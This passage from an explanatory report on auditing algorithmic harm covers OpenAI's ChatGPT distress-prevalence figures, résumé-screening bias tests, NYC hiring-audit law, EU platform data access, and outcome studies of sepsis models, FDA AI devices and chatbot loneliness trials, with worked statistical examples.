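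Sheahan does not publish how common the problems are. The labelled data used to test the judges deliberately included a higher share of problematic conversations than real traffic does, so the share of flags that were correct in the test would overstate the share in live use, as in the worked example.

### OpenAI's figures on suicidal planning

The best-known figures from an operator's own records are in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what sensitive conversations look like and how ChatGPT should respond, had outside clinicians review the guides, and used them to estimate how often such conversations occur.

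| Sign of | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Sharma and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million, which would make 0.15 per cent about 1.2 million people a week. The three rows overlap, so they cannot be added together. The two suicide figures use different definitions, so dividing one by the other would not give the number of such messages each person sends. The weekly figure is also not enough to work out how many people are affected in a year. With a stable user base, the annual share could be anywhere from 0.15 per cent, if the same people show these signs every week, to 7.8 per cent, if they are different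 people each week.

OpenAI acknowledges that a detector has to tolerate some false alarms to find enough real cases, and that small differences in method can change the results considerably. But its post gives no sensitivity, specificity, sample size or margin of error, and does not state whether the 0.15 per cent is the share that the detector flagged or an estimate corrected for its errors. If it is the flagged share, the true figure could be half as high if half the flags are wrong, or twice as high if the flags are all correct but the detector misses half the cases. Mengesha and colleagues' national estimate of mishandled conversations is subject to the same uncertainty because it builds on OpenAI's figures.

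The figures measure how many users show signs of distress, and many of these people would have been in distress without ChatGPT. Whether ChatGPT made things worse depends first on how it responded, and OpenAI published only a relative change in its responses. It estimated that, after an update to GPT-5, responses about suicide and self-harm that did not fully meet its standards became 65 per cent less common in real use. The post does not give the starting rate, so this could mean a fall from 20 per cent of responses to 7 per cent, or from 1 per cent to 0.35 per cent. About twenty times as many people would have received a bad response in the first case as in the second.

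The published test scores cannot replace it. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the updated model met OpenAI's standards 91 per cent of the time, up from 77 per cent, which cut the failure rate by about 61 per cent. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, reports two other sets of self-harm tests, in which scores rose from 87.4 to 93.3 per cent and from 80.5 to 89 per cent, cutting the failure rates by only about 47 and 44 per cent. OpenAI built the addendum's tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Choosing cases on which the old model failed also favours almost any replacement, because the new model may fail on different cases.

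In a separate check, clinicians compared responses to difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide and found 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers from the new GPT-5 than from an older model, GPT-4o. Across all the topics they reviewed, pairs of experts agreed on whether a response was desirable 71 to 77 per cent of the time. If experts disagree about a quarter of the responses, any failure rate depends partly on whose judgement the operator adopts.

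OpenAI has apparently not released updated prevalence figures since then. In a later post, it describes using "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise risks of self-harm and violence that become clear only over time, and notes that the signals can be spread over many messages or buried in ordinary conversation. If the 2025 estimates relied on a detector that judged messages one at a time, they would have missed people whose intentions were clear only from the whole exchange.

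### What the operator leaves out

For some time, OpenAI missed signs of distress in its conversation logs because it was not searching for distress or self-harm. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, its investigations team searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and the company did not see how many disturbing conversations were taking place.

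Operators also choose which measurements to publish. In October 2026, OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), the average was under 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2 per cent of teenagers used it for more than three hours without stopping. An average is a poor measure of harm that falls mainly on the heaviest users, and if ten million teenagers used ChatGPT, 2 per cent would be 200,000. OpenAI also reported that in nearly half the conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared, the user paused or left within five minutes. Nobody can tell whether the reminders had any effect without knowing how many users would have paused or left anyway.

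The same day, the non-profit Common Sense Media published tests in which ChatGPT often alerted parents late, or not at all, when teenagers' accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI replied that the testers might have finished before the parental controls became active, but Common Sense Media said some of its accounts had been linked for long enough. OpenAI could help settle the matter by publishing how many alerts its system should have sent to real parents, how many it sent and how long those took to arrive. Geo News mentions no such figures.

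Outsiders cannot calculate these rates because they have neither the conversations nor the classifier. In a partial exception, Transluce, an independent evaluator of AI systems, announced in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had given it anonymised information about how real users seek mental health support from their chatbots. Transluce used this information to make simulated conversations more realistic, which improves outside tests but does not verify the operators' own prevalence figures. To verify those, an auditor would need to draw a random sample of conversations under strict privacy rules, have clinicians label it, and run the operator's classifier on the same sample.

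Without such a check, a change in a published rate is hard to interpret. Suppose OpenAI reported next year that 0.10 per cent of weekly users showed signs of suicidal planning. Fewer users might be in distress, but OpenAI might also have narrowed its definition, switched to a classifier that misses more cases, or gained many new users who only ask for recipes. OpenAI warns that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. It could make them comparable by running the old and new methods on the same week of conversations and publishing both results. A regulator could require this without having access to the conversations.

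Even a perfect count of conversations would leave out what happens to users afterwards. When someone stops writing to a chatbot after a conversation about suicide, that person may have found help, moved to another chatbot or died, and the company's log looks the same in each case. An investigator needs evidence from outside the company, such as a relative's account or a coroner's file, to distinguish these outcomes.

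## Tests by auditors who cannot see inside the system

Auditors can learn a good deal about a system by using it, even without the operator's records. Auditors with black-box access can send inputs and see outputs, but cannot see the system's inner workings. They can submit pairs of inputs that differ in one trait, or run test accounts that pose as ordinary users. Other audits rely on records of real use that users donate, or on the operator's statistics about how different groups fared.

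### Paired inputs

*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) traces the paired design to studies of human employers, in which researchers answered real job advertisements with matched, fictitious applications and compared the callbacks. In the best-known study, published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan varied whether the applicant's name sounded White or Black.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) applies the design to language models that screen résumés. For each of 6,006 real job postings, the researchers generated four pairs of fictitious candidates, or 24,024 pairs in total. The candidates in each pair had the same education, employment history, age and gender. Only their names differed, with one typically Black and the other typically White.

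Only the pairs in which the model treats the two candidates differently show anything about bias. Suppose a model recommends only the White-named candidate in 1,400 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 1,000. White names then have an advantage of 400 in 24,024, or about 1.7 percentage points. A model that chooses its answers partly at random would also split some pairs, but about equally in each direction. With 2,400 split pairs, chance alone would rarely produce an imbalance above 100. (The allowance for chance should be somewhat larger if pairs for the same posting tend to come out the same way.)

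Earlier tests did find such differences. According to *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System*, Wilson and Caliskan found in 2024 that résumé screening with language models reproduced many of the race and gender disparities of older hiring software. That same year, An and colleagues found that changing only the names in prompts changed the models' hiring decisions.

A paired test detects bias only in the traits it varies. Reuters reported in 2018 that an internal Amazon recruiting tool had learned to penalise résumés containing the word "women's". Swapping the names on two résumés that both lacked the word would not have revealed that penalty. The results also depend on the instructions the researchers give the model. An employer's screening product may run on the same model with different instructions and its own cut-off score, so an auditor has to test the product itself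 to find out how it treats applicants.

### Test accounts

One submission isn't enough to test a video app or chatbot that adapts to each user, so researchers create accounts, often called sock puppets, that behave like a certain type of user over days or weeks. They record what the service shows each account.

In *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), researchers ran TikTok accounts that posed as minors, each showing interest in a single topic. The main phase lasted ten days and covered four topics and one location. Software analysed the videos as they played and labelled the advertising, while people monitored the accounts. The researchers observed profiling, meaning that the simulated interests affected what TikTok showed the accounts.

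The researchers acknowledge that real teenagers have several interests at once, and that TikTok adjusts its recommendations over time, so it may treat a new account differently from a two-year-old one. They also had to keep TikTok from banning the test accounts and make the accounts' locations and browsing look realistic. A setting can also spoil a test, as OpenAI argued about Common Sense Media's tests of ChatGPT's alerts to parents.

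Such studies stay small because they are expensive. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) uses AI agents to operate the accounts, which could allow far more of them. More accounts would reduce the role of chance, but they would not show how many real teenagers behave like the simulated ones. The same paper describes randomised experiments run by platforms, such as X's comparison of its algorithmic and chronological feeds, as the strongest evidence of cause. Those experiments are rare, and the platform decides whether they happen.

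### Data donated by users

Real users can fill part of this gap by handing over their own records. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people in the EU and the UK can demand a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. Researchers can then combine copies from many people without the organisation's consent.

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025) analysed records of 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in the UK, comparing the periods before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, in which an algorithm varies fares and pay. After the change, drivers earned less, Uber kept a larger share of what passengers paid, and drivers spent more time waiting for jobs. Test accounts could not have shown these losses to drivers. The drivers were volunteers, and those unhappy with their pay may have been more willing to take part. That matters less for a comparison of the same drivers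 over time than it would for an estimate of what the average driver earns. It is harder to establish whether the pricing system caused the whole fall in earnings, because other things may have changed in the same period.

Donation also works for chatbots. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) recruited 300 people through Prolific, a site for finding paid study participants, and offered each $5 for their ChatGPT conversations and $2 for completing a survey. Participants donated 138,231 conversations, about 460 per person. WildChat, a much larger public collection, averages fewer than two per user. In the survey, 45 per cent of participants said they used ChatGPT for medical advice.

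Researchers can use long histories to look for dependence that grows over months, which Sharma and colleagues could not do with single conversations. But 300 people are too few for studying rare harms. If OpenAI's figure of 0.15 per cent applied to this group, an average of 0.45 people a week would show explicit signs of suicidal planning, and in most weeks nobody would. People who have such conversations may also be the least willing to donate them.

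### Group statistics and the four-fifths guideline

An auditor who wants to know how a system treated everyone it processed usually needs figures from the operator. In hiring, the usual measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

Suppose an employer's screening tool selects 60 of 200 men and 42 of 200 women. The selection rates are 30 and 21 per cent, so the impact ratio for women is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70. Under the US four-fifths guideline, a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact. The federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law calls the guideline "merely a rule of thumb", and a ratio below 0.8 does not by itself establish illegal discrimination.

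Chance could explain part of the gap. The usual way to allow for it is to calculate the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm:

√(1/42 − 1/200 + 1/60 − 1/200) ≈ 0.175

Multiplying this by 1.96 and converting back from logarithms gives a factor of about 1.41. Dividing and multiplying 0.70 by that factor gives a 95 per cent interval from about 0.50 to 0.99. The data are just enough to suggest that the tool selects women less often, but not enough to show whether the true ratio is below 0.8.

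| Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 200 | 42 of 200 | 0.70 | 0.50 to 0.99 |
| 600 of 2,000 | 420 of 2,000 | 0.70 | 0.63 to 0.78 |
| 6 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 1.00 | 0.39 to 2.58 |

With ten times as many applicants, the same ratio is clearly below the guideline. The rates in the last row are equal, but a small employer with those figures could not rule out a serious disparity in either direction.

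The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If a tool passes 98 per cent of men and 94 per cent of women, the impact ratio is 0.96, which is close to parity, yet the tool rejects women three times as often as men. For a system that rejects or flags only a few people, such as the one in the benefits office, the auditor should also compare the rates of rejection or flagging.

### From different treatment to harm

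In a well-run paired test, the auditor submits two inputs that differ in only one trait. If the system treats them differently, that is strong evidence that the trait is the cause. The test does not show whom the system has affected in real use, or how badly.

A test can show that a screening tool scores Black-named résumés lower, but not how many applicants lose interviews as a result, because that depends on how each employer uses the score. Suppose the tool scores these résumés two points lower out of 100, and one employer interviews everyone who scores above 60. The penalty changes the result only for Black applicants who would otherwise have scored 61 or 62. If 1,000 Black people apply and 30 of them are in that range, 30 people lose an interview. At another employer, recruiters read every application and ignore the score, so nobody loses an interview because of the tool.

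Group statistics, by contrast, describe real applicants, but the 21 per cent rate for women could reflect differences in experience or in the jobs people applied for, as well as bias in the tool. An auditor who has both kinds of evidence can check whether the tool responds to sex and whether women at this employer did worse. Outcome studies are needed to find out what happened to the rejected women afterwards, and explanation tools to find out why the tool rejected a particular woman.

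### New York City's compulsory audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers and employment agencies that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have those tools audited every year. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. An independent auditor has to calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor uses the share of each group scoring above the median instead of the selection rate. The law sets no minimum impact ratio. The employer has to publish a summary of the audit on its website, including the number of people left out because their sex or race was unknown, and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

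Few audits appeared at first. For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 of them. The other 373 may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify, so an outsider cannot tell whether an employer with no posted audit is ignoring the law or has no tool that it covers.

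Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed the 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The audits appeared in 44 reports and covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500 companies. New York City kept no central collection, and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8.

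Missing data make the published ratios much less certain. Some applicants' race or sex was missing in 83 per cent of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could move each ratio by assuming that everyone with missing information belonged to one group, and that the tool selected either all of them or none. If 50 more people had applied in the hiring example without stating their sex, the selection rate for women could be anywhere from 42 of 250 to 92 of 250, and the impact ratio from 0.56 to 1.23. Under this assumption, 70 per cent of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

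Even a complete audit may not describe the employer that publishes it, because the law allows auditors to pool data from several employers using the same tool. Suppose ten employers each receive applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women. Nine select 30 per cent of each group, and the tenth selects 30 per cent of men and 15 per cent of women. The pooled impact ratio is 0.95, and the tenth employer can publish that figure although its own ratio is 0.50. Auditors may also use test data when there is too little real data. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit that had generated applicants' scores with a random number function.

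The median rule for scoring tools can hide a disparity too. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers and nine are men, women's chance of an interview is a ninth of men's.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city agency had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The staff also made test calls to the city's 311 hotline about automated hiring tools, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the agency.

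The agency had relied mainly on complaints, which are a poor way to detect a difference between groups even if every complaint reaches it. The agency agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt tell employers to expect stronger enforcement, but their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits and would benefit from stronger enforcement.

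### How fair lending programmes differ

US law has prohibited discrimination in lending for about 50 years. Regulators routinely examine banks, even without complaints or suspicions. They can ask to see how a lender tests its models, which gives them much more than black-box access.

For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how fair lending programmes work. Every interviewee at a regulated lender described a team responsible for fair lending. The team first checks a model's inputs for any that reveal or closely track race or another protected trait. The riskiest models, such as those that approve or price loans, then undergo tests that compare outcomes across groups, including impact ratios. Lenders often don't know their customers' race, so many estimate it from surnames and addresses, a method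 that a federal regulator described in a white paper.

If a lender finds a disparity, it often searches for another model that performs about as well with a smaller gap. Most interviewees described removing one input at a time and retraining the model. A few described building thousands of models and choosing the fairest of those within 1 or 2 per cent of the best performance. Local Law 144 does not require such a search. The search produces useful evidence about harm because an impact ratio alone does not show whether a gap was avoidable. If a model has a ratio of 0.70, finding an equally accurate model with a ratio of 0.85 would show that much of the gap was avoidable.

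Interviewees said that regulators' examinations, more than lawsuits, led lenders to test their models. One lawyer said that without the legal risk, the lender would not test its models this way at all. Lenders mostly tested for race and sex and neglected other protected traits because regulators did not ask about them. Regulators had set no precise standard, so methods varied widely. One lender considered a model low-risk if its predicted default rates for Black and white borrowers matched past rates, so a model could pass while repeating any unfairness in those rates. Executives could reject a fairer model because it cost too much.

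The study is good evidence of what lenders do, but it does not measure whether borrowers faced less discrimination as a result. The researchers approached more than 100 people, and those who agreed to talk may work at the more conscientious firms. Since the interviews, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed liability for disparate impact, meaning unjustified gaps in outcomes, from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently found that the Act itself still prohibits it. But the interviews suggest that many lenders will stop testing outcomes if examiners stop asking about them.

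### Platform data under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives independent researchers a right to data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It does not cover hiring tools or the benefits office's model. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, by the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two routes under Article 40. Researchers can apply directly to a platform for data that are already public, such as posts. For internal data, they need approval from a national regulator. To get it, they have to belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. They also have to show that they need the data to study a "systemic risk" in the EU, such as harm to minors, or how a platform reduces one.

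The route to internal data opened in October 2025. In the first week, the non-profit AlgorithmWatch applied for figures on how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many read only the AI-written summary. *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports a Commission official's remark that no researcher had yet obtained access. There was still no approval in mid-September, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), an account of a conference talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller.

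Researchers have to request specific data without knowing what a platform holds. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but Weller described these as superficial. Researchers studying several platforms must apply separately for each, and regulators may send questions back over several rounds. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how their own application was rejected and offer advice to others. The process is new and regulators are writing guidance, so later years may differ from the first.

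Access to public data has a longer record, and the Commission has already enforced the DSA's rules by fining X and accepting commitments from AliExpress. But platforms disagree about what counts as public, and the data they supply may not match what users saw. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) checked this with test accounts on TikTok before the 2024 US presidential election and on Instagram before the 2025 German election. Between March and June 2025, the researchers used the platforms' research interfaces to request the content their accounts had been shown. Some of it was no longer available because of deletion, moderation or changes in account settings. Researchers who start after a harm has come to light may therefore find the relevant posts gone.

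On 31 August 2026, the Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA, with extra duties applying by January 2027 (European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Those duties include assessing risks to users' mental well-being. A vetted researcher could in principle request the error rates missing from OpenAI's figures on suicidal planning, or a sample of conversations to check those figures.

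It is unclear whether OpenAI would have to hand them over. The classification is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has about 159 million users in the EU, but conversations about suicide may never involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. They add that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messages.

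## Comparing outcomes with and without the system

Group statistics can show that women fared worse than men at an employer that uses a screening tool, but not how the women would have fared without the tool. To find that out, researchers need a comparison case, which is an estimate of what would have happened without the system. The estimate has to come from other people, places or times.

### How to build a comparison case

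The most reliable method is a randomised trial, in which chance decides whose cases the system handles. The invented benefits office would split its 20,000 applications a year into two halves at random. The model would score one half, and staff would choose whom to investigate from the other, as they did before. The halves would be nearly alike in income, health, family size and everything else, including traits nobody recorded. If 6 per cent of the scored applicants fell behind on their rent, compared with 5 per cent of the others, the model would be the likely cause, because chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap between groups of 10,000.

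People can undo this balance by dropping out or ignoring their assignment. Suppose staff secretly run the model on a few worrying applications from the unscored half. If the analyst then moved those applications into the scored group, the model would look worse than it is. Analysts therefore usually compare the groups as first assigned, an approach called intention-to-treat analysis.

An office that cannot run two procedures side by side can introduce the model branch by branch, ideally in random order, and compare the branches that have it with those still waiting. The analyst compares branches within the same month, because late payments may rise everywhere in December. Branches that already have the model are a poor comparison for branches that have just received it. If investigators gradually come to trust the flags too much, harm in the early branches keeps growing, so comparing a new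 branch with them would understate the harm in the new branch.

Often the system is already running before anyone thinks of measuring its effects. Researchers can then look for a similar place that never introduced it and compare how much each place changed. This method is called difference-in-differences:

effect = (after − before, with the system) − (after − before, without the system)

Suppose one city brings in the model and a neighbouring city does not, and both record the share of claimants they pay late.

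| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| City with the model | 8% | 11% | +3 points |
| City without the model | 7% | 9% | +2 points |
| Estimated effect of the model | | | +1 point |

A before-and-after comparison of the first city would attribute all 3 points of worsening to the model. Comparing the two cities only afterwards would give an estimate of 2 points, but that includes the 1 point by which the first city was already worse before it had the model.

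The estimate of 1 point is right only if late payments in the first city would also have risen by 2 points without the model. Statisticians call this assumption parallel trends. If a factory closed there that spring and applications rose sharply, late payments might have risen by 3 points anyway, and the model would have done no harm. Analysts can look for a bad comparison by checking whether the two cities' rates moved together in earlier years, but passing this check doesn't prove that the assumption holds, because the check would miss a later change such as the factory closure.

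Researchers can also use records to match each person who encountered the system with someone who did not but who had the same age, income, medical history and so on. This comparison can mislead if the records omit a relevant difference between the two groups. Suppose doctors open a prediction tool mainly for patients who look ill, and the files do not record how ill a patient looked. Patients for whom doctors used the tool will then die more often than their matches, even if the tool is harmless.

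### Two early studies of hospital algorithms

Two studies from 2019 and 2021 persuaded many people that hospital algorithms needed independent checks. Both compared an algorithm's output with the health information in patients' records.

US health systems use commercial algorithms to decide which patients should get extra help with complex conditions. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) examined a widely used one that predicted each patient's medical costs as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care. If two people have the same diabetes and kidney disease, but one costs $10,000 a year and the other, who sees doctors less often, costs $7,000, an algorithm that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the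 second person as less in need.

Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm used to select patients for extra help. They checked its scores against patients' health and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. A developer who checked the scores against costs would find nothing wrong. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, which describes the algorithm as typical of the industry, reports that correcting the disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5. This is a calculation of what a corrected algorithm would do, not a measure of how much sicker people became because they missed out.

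The 2021 study tested a model that warns of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital software, had released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

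Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 27,697 patients at their own hospital, who had 38,455 stays between December 2018 and October 2019 (HealthDay, *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question*, 2021). The AUC was only 0.63. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the model raised an alert for nearly one in five patients, and that a patient with an alert had only a 12 per cent chance of having sepsis. The model also missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, 2026).

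Much of the gap came from differing definitions of sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and removed scores from after a clinician had acted, because a warning is of little use to a doctor who has already started treatment. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

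Other hospitals then tested the model and found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies with a total cohort of 922,754 and found an AUC of 0.65, close to the Michigan result. Results varied so much between the studies that this average is a poor guide to how the model performs at any one hospital.

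In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the first version at every site. But with the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, up from 7 to 14 per cent with the first version. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

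None of these figures measures whether the model prevented or caused deaths. An accurate warning doesn't help a patient whose doctor has already given antibiotics, and a poor one may do little harm if staff ignore it. To measure the effect on patients, researchers would have to compare deaths or treatment delays with and without the alerts. Wong and colleagues could not do this, because all four health systems had been using the first version until they switched to the second.

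### Three devices out of 1,357

Few medical AI devices have been tested this way. Abulibdeh and colleagues reviewed the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They searched the medical literature for each device's name alongside terms such as "mortality" and "readmission", and followed links from the FDA's summaries to a public register of clinical trials.

| Evidence found | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
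|---|---|---|
| Registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted on the register | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluation of patient outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

Of the 34 trials, 28 measured accuracy or another indirect sign of benefit, three measured effects on the hospital's workflow, and three were patient-centred, meaning that their main endpoint was an outcome such as death, serious illness, readmission or quality of life. "We did not expect three," one of the researchers, Sebastián Cajas Ordóñez, said of that final count in AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. Radiology had 1,059 devices and only three registered trials.

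The true number is probably higher, because the search could miss unpublished company studies, unregistered trials and trials that the FDA's pages did not link to. The review also would not count a trial that recorded deaths only as a secondary endpoint. But even if it missed nine out of ten outcome studies, the total would be only 30 devices, or about 2 per cent.

The review shows that hospitals usually cannot look up whether a device has helped or harmed patients. Adverse event reports cannot provide this information, because they have no comparison case. This does not mean that the other devices are harmful, and some may not need an outcome trial. Software that measures the size of an organ, for instance, may need only a check that its measurements are right. The review also had no comparison group of devices without AI, so it does not show that AI devices are worse tested than others.

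### Chatbots and mental health

Researchers have run more experiments of this kind on chatbots, though most are short and measure loneliness or mood rather than illness. A week-long study, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), shows why these experiments need a control group. Loneliness fell among people who talked to a companion chatbot, but it also fell in the control group. Anyone who had only compared the chatbot users before and after the study would have attributed the whole change to the chatbot. On most days, the chatbot users were still less lonely than the control group right after their sessions, so the chatbot may have given some short-term relief.

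The best-known trial, by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, had no group that went without a chatbot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

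The trial's most quoted finding is that people who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. This is only an association, because participants chose how long to talk. Fang and colleagues controlled for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have both become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more. The trial also had few heavy users, as average use was about five minutes a day and the maximum was 28 minutes.

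Random assignment supports firmer conclusions about voice and text, but two features of the trial weaken them. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled completed it, and if people upset by the chatbot were more likely to leave, the results would understate the harm. The analysis also adjusted for time spent chatting, which the assignment had changed. People with the expressive voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text, so comparing people who talked for equally long can mean comparing an unusually keen text user with an ordinary voice user. The differences in loneliness were also tiny.

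One of two trials that tested companionship more directly, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), had people either talk to a companion chatbot or play word games every day for 21 days. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. But the trial had only 183 participants, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). With about 90 people in each group, it would more often than not miss an effect smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another).

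*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, with 3,534 UK adults. The researchers altered a model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking, then randomly assigned each participant to one of the resulting versions. Of the participants, 2,028 talked to the model every weekday for four weeks, and the other 1,506 talked to it once. Relationship-seeking versions left people about 6 points sadder, on a 100-point scale, when conversations ended than relationship-avoiding versions did. People also found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging, but that gap shrank from 11 points to 4. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health. Attachment was highest with moderately relationship-seeking versions, and Kirk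 and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was mildly relationship-seeking.

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a student trial of Flourish, an app built to support well-being. The app helped students maintain positive feelings but had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety or anger. These results are weak evidence about the effects of general chatbots, which are not designed for this purpose.

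In the newest trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the US to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group, and the published p-value implies a 95 per cent interval of about 0.01 to 0.19. The 14-day group also saw more people in person. There was no significant effect on mood or general well-being. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help instead.

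This is the most direct evidence that everyday chatbot use can make people slightly lonelier, but it is fragile. About 26 per cent of the one-day group did not complete the final survey, compared with 14 per cent of the 14-day group. A reanalysis that adjusted for these dropouts gave similar results, though it could account only for traits the researchers had recorded. Participants also knew which group they were in, and were paid $80 for abstaining for 14 days but $5.71 for one day. Either could have affected their answers about loneliness.

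Longer studies have had to rely on observation. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept up intense or personal use had slightly lower well-being and spent less time with other people. Zhang and colleagues suggest that chatbots may displace human company. But they measured later chatbot use, time with people and later well-being in the same survey, so the order could be reversed. Somebody who becomes depressed may stop seeing friends and then turn to a chatbot.

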